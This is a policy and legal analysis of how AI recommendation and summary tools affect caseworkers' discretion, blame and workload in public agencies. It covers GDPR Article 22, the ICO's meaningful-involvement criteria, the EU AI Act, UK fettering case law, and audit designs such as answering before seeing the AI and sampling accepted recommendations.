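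But hearings take time, so other claimants wait longer. Not every hearing meets this standard, either. Defendants in the bail court formally had a hearing, but a judge who had decided beforehand and asked no questions was not meaningfully listening to them.

Mercy is another reason why narrower discretion may be a loss. An official shows mercy when she spares someone a penalty that the rules allow her to impose, for instance because he has just buried his wife. A tool trained to predict missed appointments does not assess whether she should. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) contrasts bail with sentencing, where judges have to balance aims that are hard to measure, such as retribution and mercy. Its method would not work for sentencing, because a judge who departs from a prediction there may be pursuing another legitimate aim. But mercy can be unfair. Officials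 may feel sorry mainly for people who resemble them, and a claimant who gets no mercy rarely finds out that someone else did.

People also want somebody to answer for a decision. An official can explain why she refused a claim, respond when the claimant says she has misunderstood, and reverse the refusal. If an agency published a software rule and let people challenge it, the agency could answer for that rule too, perhaps more openly than for the habits of a hundred officials. But the designer of the rule has never heard of the claimant and cannot say whether the rule suits his case. The argument for an answerable official assumes that she was able to decide differently. If she had only two minutes and a summary of the case, she cannot explain much about the refusal she signed.

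### When a limited number of overrides helps

An agency that fully trusts neither the tool nor its staff could let staff override the tool a limited number of times. Pokharel and colleagues use an override-budget model to explain when such a limit does little harm.

In each period of the model, two households need help but only one can get it. The standing rule chooses the needier household. The caseworker can override the rule and choose the other one, which raises total welfare if that household would benefit more. In the basic model this is true half the time. The gain from an override is the difference between the two households' benefits.

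Her overrides are limited, so she uses one only if the gain now is at least as large as the value of saving it for later. The more overrides she has left, the lower this threshold is.

How often she should override depends on whether the gains are all similar or a few are far larger than the rest. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the overall size of the gains has no effect. If every gain were 100 times as large, the threshold would be 100 times as high and she would make the same choices. The following figures are a made-up example with two periods and one override.

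| | Similar gains | A few very large gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when the caseworker disagrees with the rule | Always 10 | 2 in nine cases out of ten, 82 in the tenth |
| Average gain when she disagrees | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold in the first period | 5 | 5 |
| When she should override in the first period | Whenever she disagrees | Only for a gain of 82 |
| Expected total gain with one override | 7.5 | 8.85 |
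| Expected total gain with no limit | 10 | 10 |

The limit on overrides removes 25 percent of the possible gain when the gains from each override are similar, but less than 12 percent when a few are very large. The limit therefore does less harm in work where most overrides achieve little and a few prevent a disaster, provided officials save their overrides for those few.

The model cannot be used to judge whether officials' overrides are any good, because it assumes that the caseworker sees the gain exactly and never makes things worse. Most of the bail judges did make things worse, and a smaller budget of overrides would have produced better results in their case. The model also measures success by total welfare. Each override passes over the needier household, so someone who thinks the neediest should come first would count many of these gains as losses. The St. Louis records that Pokharel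 and colleagues examined do not include how much each household gained, so they cannot be used to check whether caseworkers there saved their overrides for the families who would gain most.

### The case for accountable discretion

Discretion and accountability usually conflict, since decisions tailored to individual cases are hard to audit. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI could increase both. Staff would get more freedom, while software would take over routine tasks, gather the facts for difficult cases and keep a record that managers could check.

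*Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*, Goldsmith's article for a general audience in Vital City, describes New Yorkers who wanted older people to have more time to cross a wide street. The traffic manual did not allow it. An engineer with crash data, pedestrian counts and residents' ages on her screen could change the signal at once, but only if the city also relaxed the manual. Goldsmith accepts that civil service and management rules would need to change too.

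Goldsmith and Yang describe their paper as primarily conceptual, and its diagram of rising discretion and accountability does not plot any data. They cite some encouraging cases. Officials in the Valencia region of Spain treat software warnings about public contracts as a starting point and may dismiss them. In the Swedish city of Malmö, automating routine benefits work made room for more frequent meetings with clients. These cases suggest that staff kept their discretion and sometimes gained time to use it, but they do not establish that decisions improved.

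Other cases in the paper suggest the opposite. Employability scores nudged Swiss job advisers towards easier clients and away from those who needed more help. In the Netherlands, a system for monitoring subsidies recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used, so a supervisor with a full record of decisions may still lack the information they most need.

The child protection trial is better evidence that a tool can help people use their judgment, but it did not test whether closer supervision helps. Elections offer a rough test of scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual decisions. Scrutiny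 from a supervisor who reads an official's reasons may well work better than scrutiny from voters. But if she only looks for staff whose figures differ from their colleagues', her staff have the same motive as the judges to play safe.

### Skills that officials stop using

An official who always has a tool's help may become worse at deciding without it. The best recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there started using AI to spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

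The study did not assign the tool at random, and the patients doctors examined without AI after the tool was introduced may have differed from earlier patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have been less attentive when the tool was off.

Automation may erode pilots' mental skills more than their manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with less automation than usual. Their hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casework consists almost entirely of mental tasks, but there seems to be no comparable study of caseworkers.

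How much officials stand to lose depends on how skilled they were before. Experience did not make the bail judges better, perhaps because they seldom learned whether they had been right, and other officials who get no feedback may also have built little skill over years of practice. The risk is more serious for people still learning. British asylum officials typically leave after about 11 months, so many of those now starting may never learn to find the decisive fact in a 50-page transcript without a summary, and they would need that skill to notice that a summary had left the fact out.

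### Blame without control

Officials can also remain responsible for decisions they no longer control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it takes the blame, which protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made mistakes. But the control room did not give them a direct reading of the water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters.

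Something similar could happen to the asylum official whose summary leaves out the second police visit. The Home Office requires her to read all the evidence. If she skims the transcript to meet a target and refuses the claim, an inquiry could correctly find that she broke the rule. It might never examine who set the target or who decided to release summaries without checking each one. Her legal discretion is as wide as before, so formally she is still fully responsible, even though she has less time to exercise that discretion.

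This seems to conflict with Albright's finding that recommendations protected Kentucky judges from blame. The kind of tool may explain the difference. A judge who follows a recommendation can point to it if the case goes badly. An official who relies on a summary can't, because the summary contained no recommendation and the rules required her to read the transcript. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. Elish's examples are famous accidents, so they cannot show how often ordinary officials take the blame for a system's failure. An inquiry into a single refusal could at least establish how much time the official had for the file.

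## What the law counts as real human involvement

An official who signs a refusal after two minutes with an AI summary has formally made the decision, but the law may not treat it as hers. Data protection law gives people extra rights against decisions that software makes alone, so courts and regulators need a test for when a person's part in a decision is too small to count. Separate rules on public powers require an official with discretion to exercise it herself, and newer AI laws require agencies to put a competent person in charge of certain systems.

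### When a signed decision is still automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Article 22 makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The last exception matters most to public agencies, because a legislature can let an agency automate its decisions if the law also includes suitable safeguards.

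Agencies could easily avoid Article 22 if a signature alone counted as human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch student-grant officers who pressed a button in the early 1980s would probably not have met that standard.

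The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights used in the calculation as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the lending decisions.

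The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If the score had counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain it to the woman, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it.

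Under this judgment, if a contractor scores benefit claims for fraud and officials stop payment in nearly every case with a high score, the scoring itself may be the decision, even though an official signs each letter. This is less clear when an agency runs its own tool, because the Court was concerned about a gap in protection when three parties are involved. A court might ask only whether the agency's official meaningfully reviewed the case.

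The Court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as drawing on it strongly. It relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, as a comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog, points out. That description specifically covered what happened to people with low scores. A court applying the test to RisCanvi or VioGén would therefore need more than their 95 percent agreement rates, because an office could agree with its tool in 95 percent of all cases and still examine every recommendation that would harm someone.

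Classifying a decision as human can make it harder for the claimant to get an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. Rijo adds that an organisation claiming a trade secret must take that claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer. If an agency maintains that its official made the decision, the claimant may have to disprove this before she can obtain the explanation, and she will rarely know how long the official spent on her file.

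### The British test

Britain kept the EU rule when it left the Union but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. As quoted by Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency may automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

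If staff in a benefits office approve a tool's proposals without reading them, the office may therefore be doing something it could lawfully have automated. It would then be at fault for denying claimants the rights that come with an automated decision. The same conduct would be harder to defend in an asylum office, because asylum claims usually involve religion, ethnic origin or political opinions, and the law still restricts automated decisions based on such data.

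The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. A person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
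- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

She should do this for every decision, because spot checks would leave some unchecked. The agency should also keep a record of what she did.

Designing the system does not count as human involvement, and neither does merely entering the data. Under the rule on data entry, the judgment Poland's job counsellors used in choosing which answers to tick would count for little. This is somewhat reasonable, since the unemployed could not correct those answers.

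The official with a target of seven cases a day has time to check only four. If her tool proposes a decision in every case and she approves the other three unread, those three decisions are solely automated under the ICO's approach, even though she signed all seven with the same training and authority. Her workload has changed the legal status of those three decisions, yet none of the criteria mentions time, workload or how managers appraise her.

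Summaries written by an AI assistant are harder to classify. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion reached after some consideration or analysis, and a summary of an interview may not contain a conclusion. An official who reads only the summary and then refuses the claim has drawn the conclusion herself. It would be odd to call her refusal automated, even if she ignored the best evidence. Her failure to consider that evidence has to be addressed under other legal rules.

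The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that a final version was due that summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they implement meaningful human involvement.

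### Oversight duties in AI law

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its strictest duties cover uses it lists as high-risk, such as assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and helping authorities examine asylum applications. Article 14 requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

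Awareness is a modest aim, because an official may know that people rely too heavily on recommendations and still have no time to check the one on her screen. Article 26, which applies to the organisation using the system, goes a little further by requiring it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A court could read "support" to include enough time for each case, but the Act does not define it, and an agency could argue that a manual and a helpline are enough.

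Another exemption covers systems that only perform a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A supplier might claim it for software that summarises interviews, arguing that the official's assessment comes later. The Court of Justice refused to treat credit scores as mere preparation under Article 22, but a summary might not evaluate a person the way a score does.

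The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

American federal agencies already have oversight duties under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have a way to seek human review or appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any system that fell short or obtain a waiver.

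The memorandum's "principal basis" test resembles the Court of Justice's, but the agency is the first to judge whether its own tool meets it. The Department of Veterans Affairs could argue that a disability rating rests on the rater's reading of the evidence rather than on the summary from Automated Decision Support. That argument is weaker if the rater has time to read only the summary. Because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies and not a statute, a veteran would have difficulty enforcing it in court.

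New Zealand moved towards letting software decide welfare claims in 2026, when its parliament passed the Social Security Modernisation Bill under urgency, a procedure that shortens debate. The public service union, the PSA, objects in its press release *Maxim Institute report should be wake up call for Govt* that the law makes automated decisions on welfare benefits possible while the government is cutting 8,700 jobs. The union represents people whose jobs are at stake, and the press release does not describe the law's safeguards. Where a law allows software to decide benefit claims, claimants depend less on an official carefully checking the decision before signing it and more on whether they can get an explanation and a proper reconsideration.

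### The rule against fettering a discretion

Courts in Britain and other common-law countries have long applied their own rule that an official with a statutory discretion must not "fetter" it. This means she must not commit herself so firmly in advance that she can no longer consider an unusual case.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, decided by the House of Lords in 1970. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each and applied for an investment grant. The government refused because its policy was to pay nothing for items under £25. The company lost. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

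An agency can lawfully use a tool's recommendations in the same way. Its officials may follow them in nearly every case if they would still listen to the man who missed his interview to look after his mother. But they may not hand the decision over to the tool. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, also from 1970, a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse permission unless the agriculture minister dropped his opposition. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. An official who refuses every claim that her software marks for refusal lets the software decide in much the same way.

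A target for agreement with the tool comes close to a fetter on an official's discretion. Suppose the target lets her depart from the tool in only 20 of 1,000 cases. Once she has done so 20 times, she can depart from it for the next person with something new to say only by missing the target. The agency could reply that missing a target is not unlawful and that she remains free to do so. A court would then have to decide how much weight to give that freedom if she could lose her job for using it.

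Throughput targets are less likely to break the rule against fettering discretion, because they do not favour any particular result. An official with 20 claims to finish today can still telephone the man about his mother. If she closes his claim without considering his letter, he can ask a court to quash the decision because she ignored relevant evidence, but winning on that ground would leave the quota in place. To show that the quota fettered officials' discretion, he would need evidence that they had stopped making exceptions, which might be spread across thousands of files he has no right to see. The screen menu that lists a claimant's own illness but not a relative's would be easier to challenge, because it works like a written rule with no place for his reason.

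### The opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools

The fullest legal analysis of AI summaries in casework is the Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), an opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They concluded that the Home Office's use of its interview-summary and policy-search tools is open to challenge on several grounds, but not for fettering officials' discretion. From the information available in February 2026, they thought officials were using the tools as an aid and did not appear to be giving up their own judgment, though this could change depending on how the tools work in practice.

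The barristers' main concern was relevant evidence. The official who decides a claim must herself consider everything material to it, and it is not enough for the software to have processed it. They see no legal problem if she reads the whole transcript as well as the summary. But if she relies on a summary that leaves out the second police visit, the refusal may be unlawful, even though she exercised her own judgment on everything she saw. The requirement to consider relevant evidence therefore covers a kind of failure that the test for automated decisions tends to miss.

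The opinion also relies on a duty to make reasonable inquiries before adopting a tool. In the barristers' view, the Home Office had to measure how often both tools produce inaccurate output and whether they affect the quality of decisions. It also had to consider bias and alternatives. One alternative they suggest is an index that points the official to the paragraphs on a topic such as torture, without rewriting what the claimant said. They add that fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants about the tools and show them the summaries, because a claimant is well placed to spot a mistake about her own life.

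The government's position, as Norris told Parliament in December 2025, is that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". The barristers agreed that the law doesn't allow the tools to do this, but doubted that it never happens in practice, because "time-stressed" officials may come to rely on the summaries by default. They also saw a tension in the Home Office's case, since a tool can hardly save much time if officials must still read everything it summarises.

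That last argument is a little too strong. In the Home Office's pilot, officials with summaries still spent about two-thirds of the usual time on the transcript. A reader who already knows the outline of a story can get through it faster, so officials could have saved some time and still read it all. The pilot did not establish that everyone did, and the barristers wanted technical controls and an audit trail to make sure of it. An audit trail could record that an official opened the transcript, but it would be weaker evidence that she had thought about it.

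The Home Office has said it did not tell claimants about the summary tool because the official must review the full transcript anyway. If a court found that targets left officials too little time for that review, the government would lose much of its answer to the complaints about missing evidence and secrecy.

The barristers wrote their opinion for a campaign group, so it lacks the authority of a court judgment. They also worked without the Home Office's internal assessments, which it had refused to publish. Under the government's *AI Playbook*, departments should keep "meaningful human control at the right stage", but the barristers thought it unlikely that the law obliges the Home Office to follow the Playbook as a whole. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office later confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles and pointed to the pilots to explain why. The pilots ended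 two months before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but both tools went into full use after that.

### Guidance for social care in England

In November 2026 the British government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adult social care in England. It covers uses such as transcribing conversations, summarising case notes and searching long case histories. According to News Anyway, it sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, mainly for local councils. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said organisations "must take responsibility" for governing AI and supporting its use.

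The guidance is non-statutory, so a council does not break the law just by departing from it. It may still have legal weight, because a court could ask why a council ignored relevant national advice. Councils also remain bound by data protection law and by their duties to children and adults who need care. A social worker who thinks she has too little time to correct an AI draft can cite the guidance to her manager, but it does not give her a right to more time.

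The government promoted the guidance with figures from Swindon's pilot in adult social care. Writing took less time, and the average assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30. The shorter conversations are harder to interpret than the faster write-ups, because a social worker who no longer types while listening may need less time or may be hearing less. If councils treat 30 minutes as the new standard, social workers will have less time with each person, although the tool was meant to give them more.

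### Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from several countries. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. His first objection is that people are generally poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that the usual remedies, such as explanations and training, have not reliably improved their judgment.

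Green's second objection follows from the first. If officials cannot do what the policy expects, the policy makes a faulty tool look safe. The agency can adopt software it would not trust to decide alone because a person checks it, and then blame that person when the software fails. Green would require the agency, before adopting a tool, to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

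Green's proposal would be demanding. The Home Office piloted its tool using only screened summaries, then released it without that screening, so under the proposal it could not have relied on officials' reading of the summaries as the safeguard.

Later research gives some reason to be less pessimistic about the people involved. The child protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial seem to have made better decisions than their tool would have alone, although the caseworkers in Los Angeles often followed wrong suggestions. The teams had information that their tool lacked, and a general legal duty cannot guarantee that people will have such information.

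Other scholars accept that overseers are fallible and try to specify what they need. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, suitable access to information, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Quotas can weaken the last two conditions, since an exhausted official has less self-control and one who fears dismissal has a reason to ignore problems. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that individual overseers may fail, for instance by having groups make decisions and limiting how long people serve.

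Green's proposal also has a drawback, because claimants must wait while an agency gathers its evidence, and the unaided process may be slow or biased in the meantime. It would be unreasonable to demand proof of good oversight for a new tool but not for the overloaded office it is meant to help. A fair comparison would test both with the caseloads officials will actually have.

### How far these rules reach workload

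None of these rules sets a maximum caseload or forbids managers from ranking staff by the number of cases they close. The AI Act's duty to provide "necessary support" comes closest in wording, but it does not apply until December 2027. The ICO requires a real review in every case, which implies enough time for one, but it leaves the agency to work out how much. An American claims rater works under both her agency's duty to oversee high-impact AI and the new cap on high performance ratings, and the cap may reward her for moving on to the next claim.

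British courts have occasionally intervened because a process was too fast. In *Detention Action v First-tier Tribunal* (2015), the Court of Appeal struck down a fast-track timetable for asylum appeals by people in detention because its time limits were so tight that a significant number of appeals could not be fair. The case concerned how long claimants and their lawyers had to prepare, but the reasoning could extend to a daily quota that left officials too little time to read cases properly.

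A claimant who tried this would face an obstacle in *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), where the Supreme Court held that a policy is not unlawful merely because some officials may act unlawfully under it. The policy has to authorise or approve the unlawful conduct. A target of eight cases a day is not an instruction to skip the transcript, and the Home Office has a rule that officials must read it. The claimant would have to persuade the court that nobody could both follow the rule and meet the target.

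Workload is therefore most likely to matter in a case as evidence. Under the GDPR, an agency must be able to show that it complies with data protection principles, and the ICO expects it to record how a person took part in each decision. If the records show that an official closed 40 claims in a day and that each file took an hour to read, the agency will struggle to prove that she reviewed them all. Appraisal rules could also be evidence. A memo that threatens to dismiss staff for departing too often from the tool's output would be good evidence that they had little authority in practice to depart from it.

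## Ways to keep human judgment substantive in practice

The law rarely limits how many cases an official must decide in a day, so her chance of disagreeing with a tool depends mostly on how her agency organises the work. Researchers have tested few of the possible remedies on public officials, so much of the evidence comes from medicine and from online experiments with lay people.

### Timing the check before raising the quota

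An agency that measures only how much time a tool saves will probably turn all the saved time into a higher quota. To avoid this, it could also time the checks. In the earlier example, each case took 60 minutes with the tool and another 15 to check. The agency should also allow time for fixing the problems that checks reveal. If one check in ten leads to 30 minutes of extra work, the average case takes 78 minutes. An official can then complete about 6.2 cases in a 480-minute day, so a target of six is still realistic.

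Spending more time on each case lowers output. If each official in an office of 100 decides six cases a day instead of eight, the office makes 200 fewer decisions daily, and some claimants will wait longer. Better software could recover part of the loss. If links from the summary to the file cut the basic check to five minutes, the average case would take 68 minutes and each official could decide seven a day.

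Large backlogs make it tempting to skip calculating how long human review will take. Nevada has been developing a tool to transcribe hearings, summarise the evidence and recommend a result in about 40,000 unemployment appeals. Spending half an hour checking each appeal would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. According to the Roosevelt Institute, legal experts warn that reviewers may feel pressure to decide quickly when an agency adopts a system to speed up decisions.

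Setting time aside for checks does not ensure that officials do them. If closing a seventh case still improves an official's appraisal, she may skip the checks to close it. The agency would therefore have to stop rewarding output above the target, which is difficult where managers must rank staff against one another. Nobody appears to have run a trial of such a quota in a benefits office.

### Judging speed together with reversals

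Managers could also report how many of a team's decisions were later overturned by a reviewer or tribunal, alongside the number of cases the team closed. This gives staff a reason to care about mistakes that surface after they have finished with a case.

Institutions need to record appeal results under the month of the original decision. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims in January, 100 claimants appeal and 30 win. The office has lost 30 percent of the appeals, but only 3 percent of its refusals have been overturned. Another office refuses 1,000 claims, but only 40 claimants appeal and 16 win. It has lost 40 percent of its appeals and had 1.6 percent of its refusals overturned. The second office may make better decisions, or its claimants may not know they can appeal.

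Reversals on appeal arrive months after the decision, and one official will have too few for a fair comparison with her colleagues. Reversal figures are therefore safer for assessing teams than individuals. Officials may approve doubtful claims to avoid reversals, because people seldom appeal against an approval, so an agency should also have reviewers check a random sample of approvals.

Rewarding accuracy can make people rely less on AI advice. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where the AI advice was usually wrong, participants who could earn money for accuracy sought and followed it less often and gave more correct answers. With a tool that is right nine times in ten, however, the same caution might lead people to reject good advice.

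Participants with access to the advice also became almost entirely unwilling to say that they did not know, and the payments restored only a little of that willingness. For a caseworker, admitting that she does not know usually means asking for another document or calling the claimant. A quota that counts only closed cases gives her no credit for this. The agency could give partial credit for a justified request, with a limit so that staff do not use requests to postpone difficult cases.

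### Recording the official's own view first

An official who must record her own view before seeing the tool's recommendation cannot anchor on that recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer first. The researchers called these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they were meant to make people think before accepting advice.

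When the AI was wrong, participants identified the right ingredient 27 percent of the time under the forcing designs, compared with 8 percent when the suggestion appeared immediately. Without any AI, the figure was 49 percent, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to bad advice. Across all the pictures, accuracy was about the same with and without forcing. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short delay. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice.

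In a later experiment closer to public casework, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge criminal cases from witness statements, with assessments from a fictitious AI modelled on the prison tool RisCanvi. In the one case where the AI was wrong, 66 percent of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 37 percent of those who judged after seeing it.

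Most of that advantage disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it. Only 43 percent of them ended with the right answer, not significantly better than the 34 percent among people who had confirmed or modified the assessment at the start. Of the 74 people in the first group, only 10 adopted the AI's mistake outright, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. When the AI was right, those who saw its assessment before judging did better.

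The veterinary radiologists in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues were much less willing to change their answers. Those who answered before seeing the AI's assessment revised only 70 of 10,560 findings afterward. They revised about 5 percent of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were overall, so they probably rejected some good advice.

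Confidence may explain part of the contrast between these experts and the lay participants. In an analysis of 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the sample is small. If the pattern holds for officials, recording a view before seeing the AI's answer will preserve confident people's mistakes as well as their good judgments.

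In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors work on written cases with a system based on GPT-4, and compared answering before the AI with answering after it. Doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when they answered first and 85 percent when the AI answered first. The two orders did not differ significantly overall, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

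The order also affected the AI's answers. When doctors went first, the AI's list contained all three of their initial diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An agency should therefore hide an official's view from the tool until the tool has answered. Otherwise, she may mistake a repetition of her own opinion for independent support.

The doctors took an average of 57 seconds longer per case when they went first, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. Going first adds more time when the tool's main purpose is to save reading. If asylum officials had to read the whole transcript before opening its summary, they would lose most of the 23 minutes that the summary saved in the pilot. Requiring this in a random tenth of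 cases would add at most about two minutes per case, averaged across all cases.

Officials could be required to enter a provisional decision and the most important fact behind it before they see the AI's recommendation. If the decision and recommendation differ, the official could return to the relevant page or, in a serious case, ask a colleague. The software should keep the official's first answer. But an official in a hurry may enter anything to unlock the recommendation, or try to guess it to avoid a recorded disagreement.

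These first answers would also let the agency measure deference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct initial decision to follow wrong advice. Suppose an official's first view differs from the tool's in 150 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers find that she was right in 60 of them. If she switched to the tool's wrong answer in 45 of those 60, she over-relied on it in 75% of them. The other 850 cases don't show whether she relied on the tool, because her first view already matched its advice.

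### Sampling the recommendations that staff accept

The VA auditors looked only at overrides, so they could not estimate how many software errors raters had accepted. An agency can estimate that number by having reviewers decide a random sample of accepted cases again.

If 5 percent of accepted recommendations are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error, because the chance of it containing none is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. A sample of this size can show that errors are getting through, but it is too small to measure how many.

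For a margin of error of *m* at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the required sample is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *m*²

where *r* is the expected error rate. With a rate of 5 percent and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 460 files. If each file takes a reviewer half an hour, a sample of 60 takes 30 hours and one of 460 takes 230 hours, nearly six weeks of full-time work. A small office could spread the larger sample over a year.

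Rare errors take larger samples to find. If one accepted recommendation in 200 is wrong, a sample of 60 files has only about a 26 percent chance of including an error. The agency would need to sample about 600 files to raise that chance to 95 percent. Managers should therefore not rely on an error-free sample of 60 to rule out rare mistakes that could ruin someone's life.

Managers may also want reviewers to check more of the decisions that can do the most harm. Suppose staff accept 9,000 recommendations to approve a claim and 1,000 to refuse one. A simple random sample of 460 would include only about 46 refusals. Reviewers could instead examine 230 of each. If they found seven errors among the approvals and 23 among the refusals, the error rates would be 3 percent and 10 percent. Weighted by the number of decisions of each kind, the overall rate would be 3.7 percent.

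The acceptance sample is more useful when combined with an override audit. Suppose officials accept 9,500 of 10,000 recommendations, and 5 percent of the accepted ones, or 475, are wrong. They override the other 500, correctly in 400 cases. The tool has then made 875 errors, and officials have caught 46 percent of them.

Reviewers can defer to the tool just as officials do, so they should decide from the full file before they see either the tool's recommendation or the official's decision. This makes each review slower. Two reviewers could separately assess part of the sample to show how often careful people disagree.

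### Testing staff with known errors

Audits find mistakes weeks after staff have made them. An agency can check sooner whether staff are paying attention by mixing fictional files in with the real ones and planting a known error in the tool's output for those files. An asylum office could use a summary that omits the most important event in a transcript. The Home Office did not try this in its pilot.

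*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a similar method with 214 online participants, who assessed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers planted plausible errors, such as a missing step, in three of the plans and none in the other two. A caseworker test also needs files without planted errors, because otherwise an official who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

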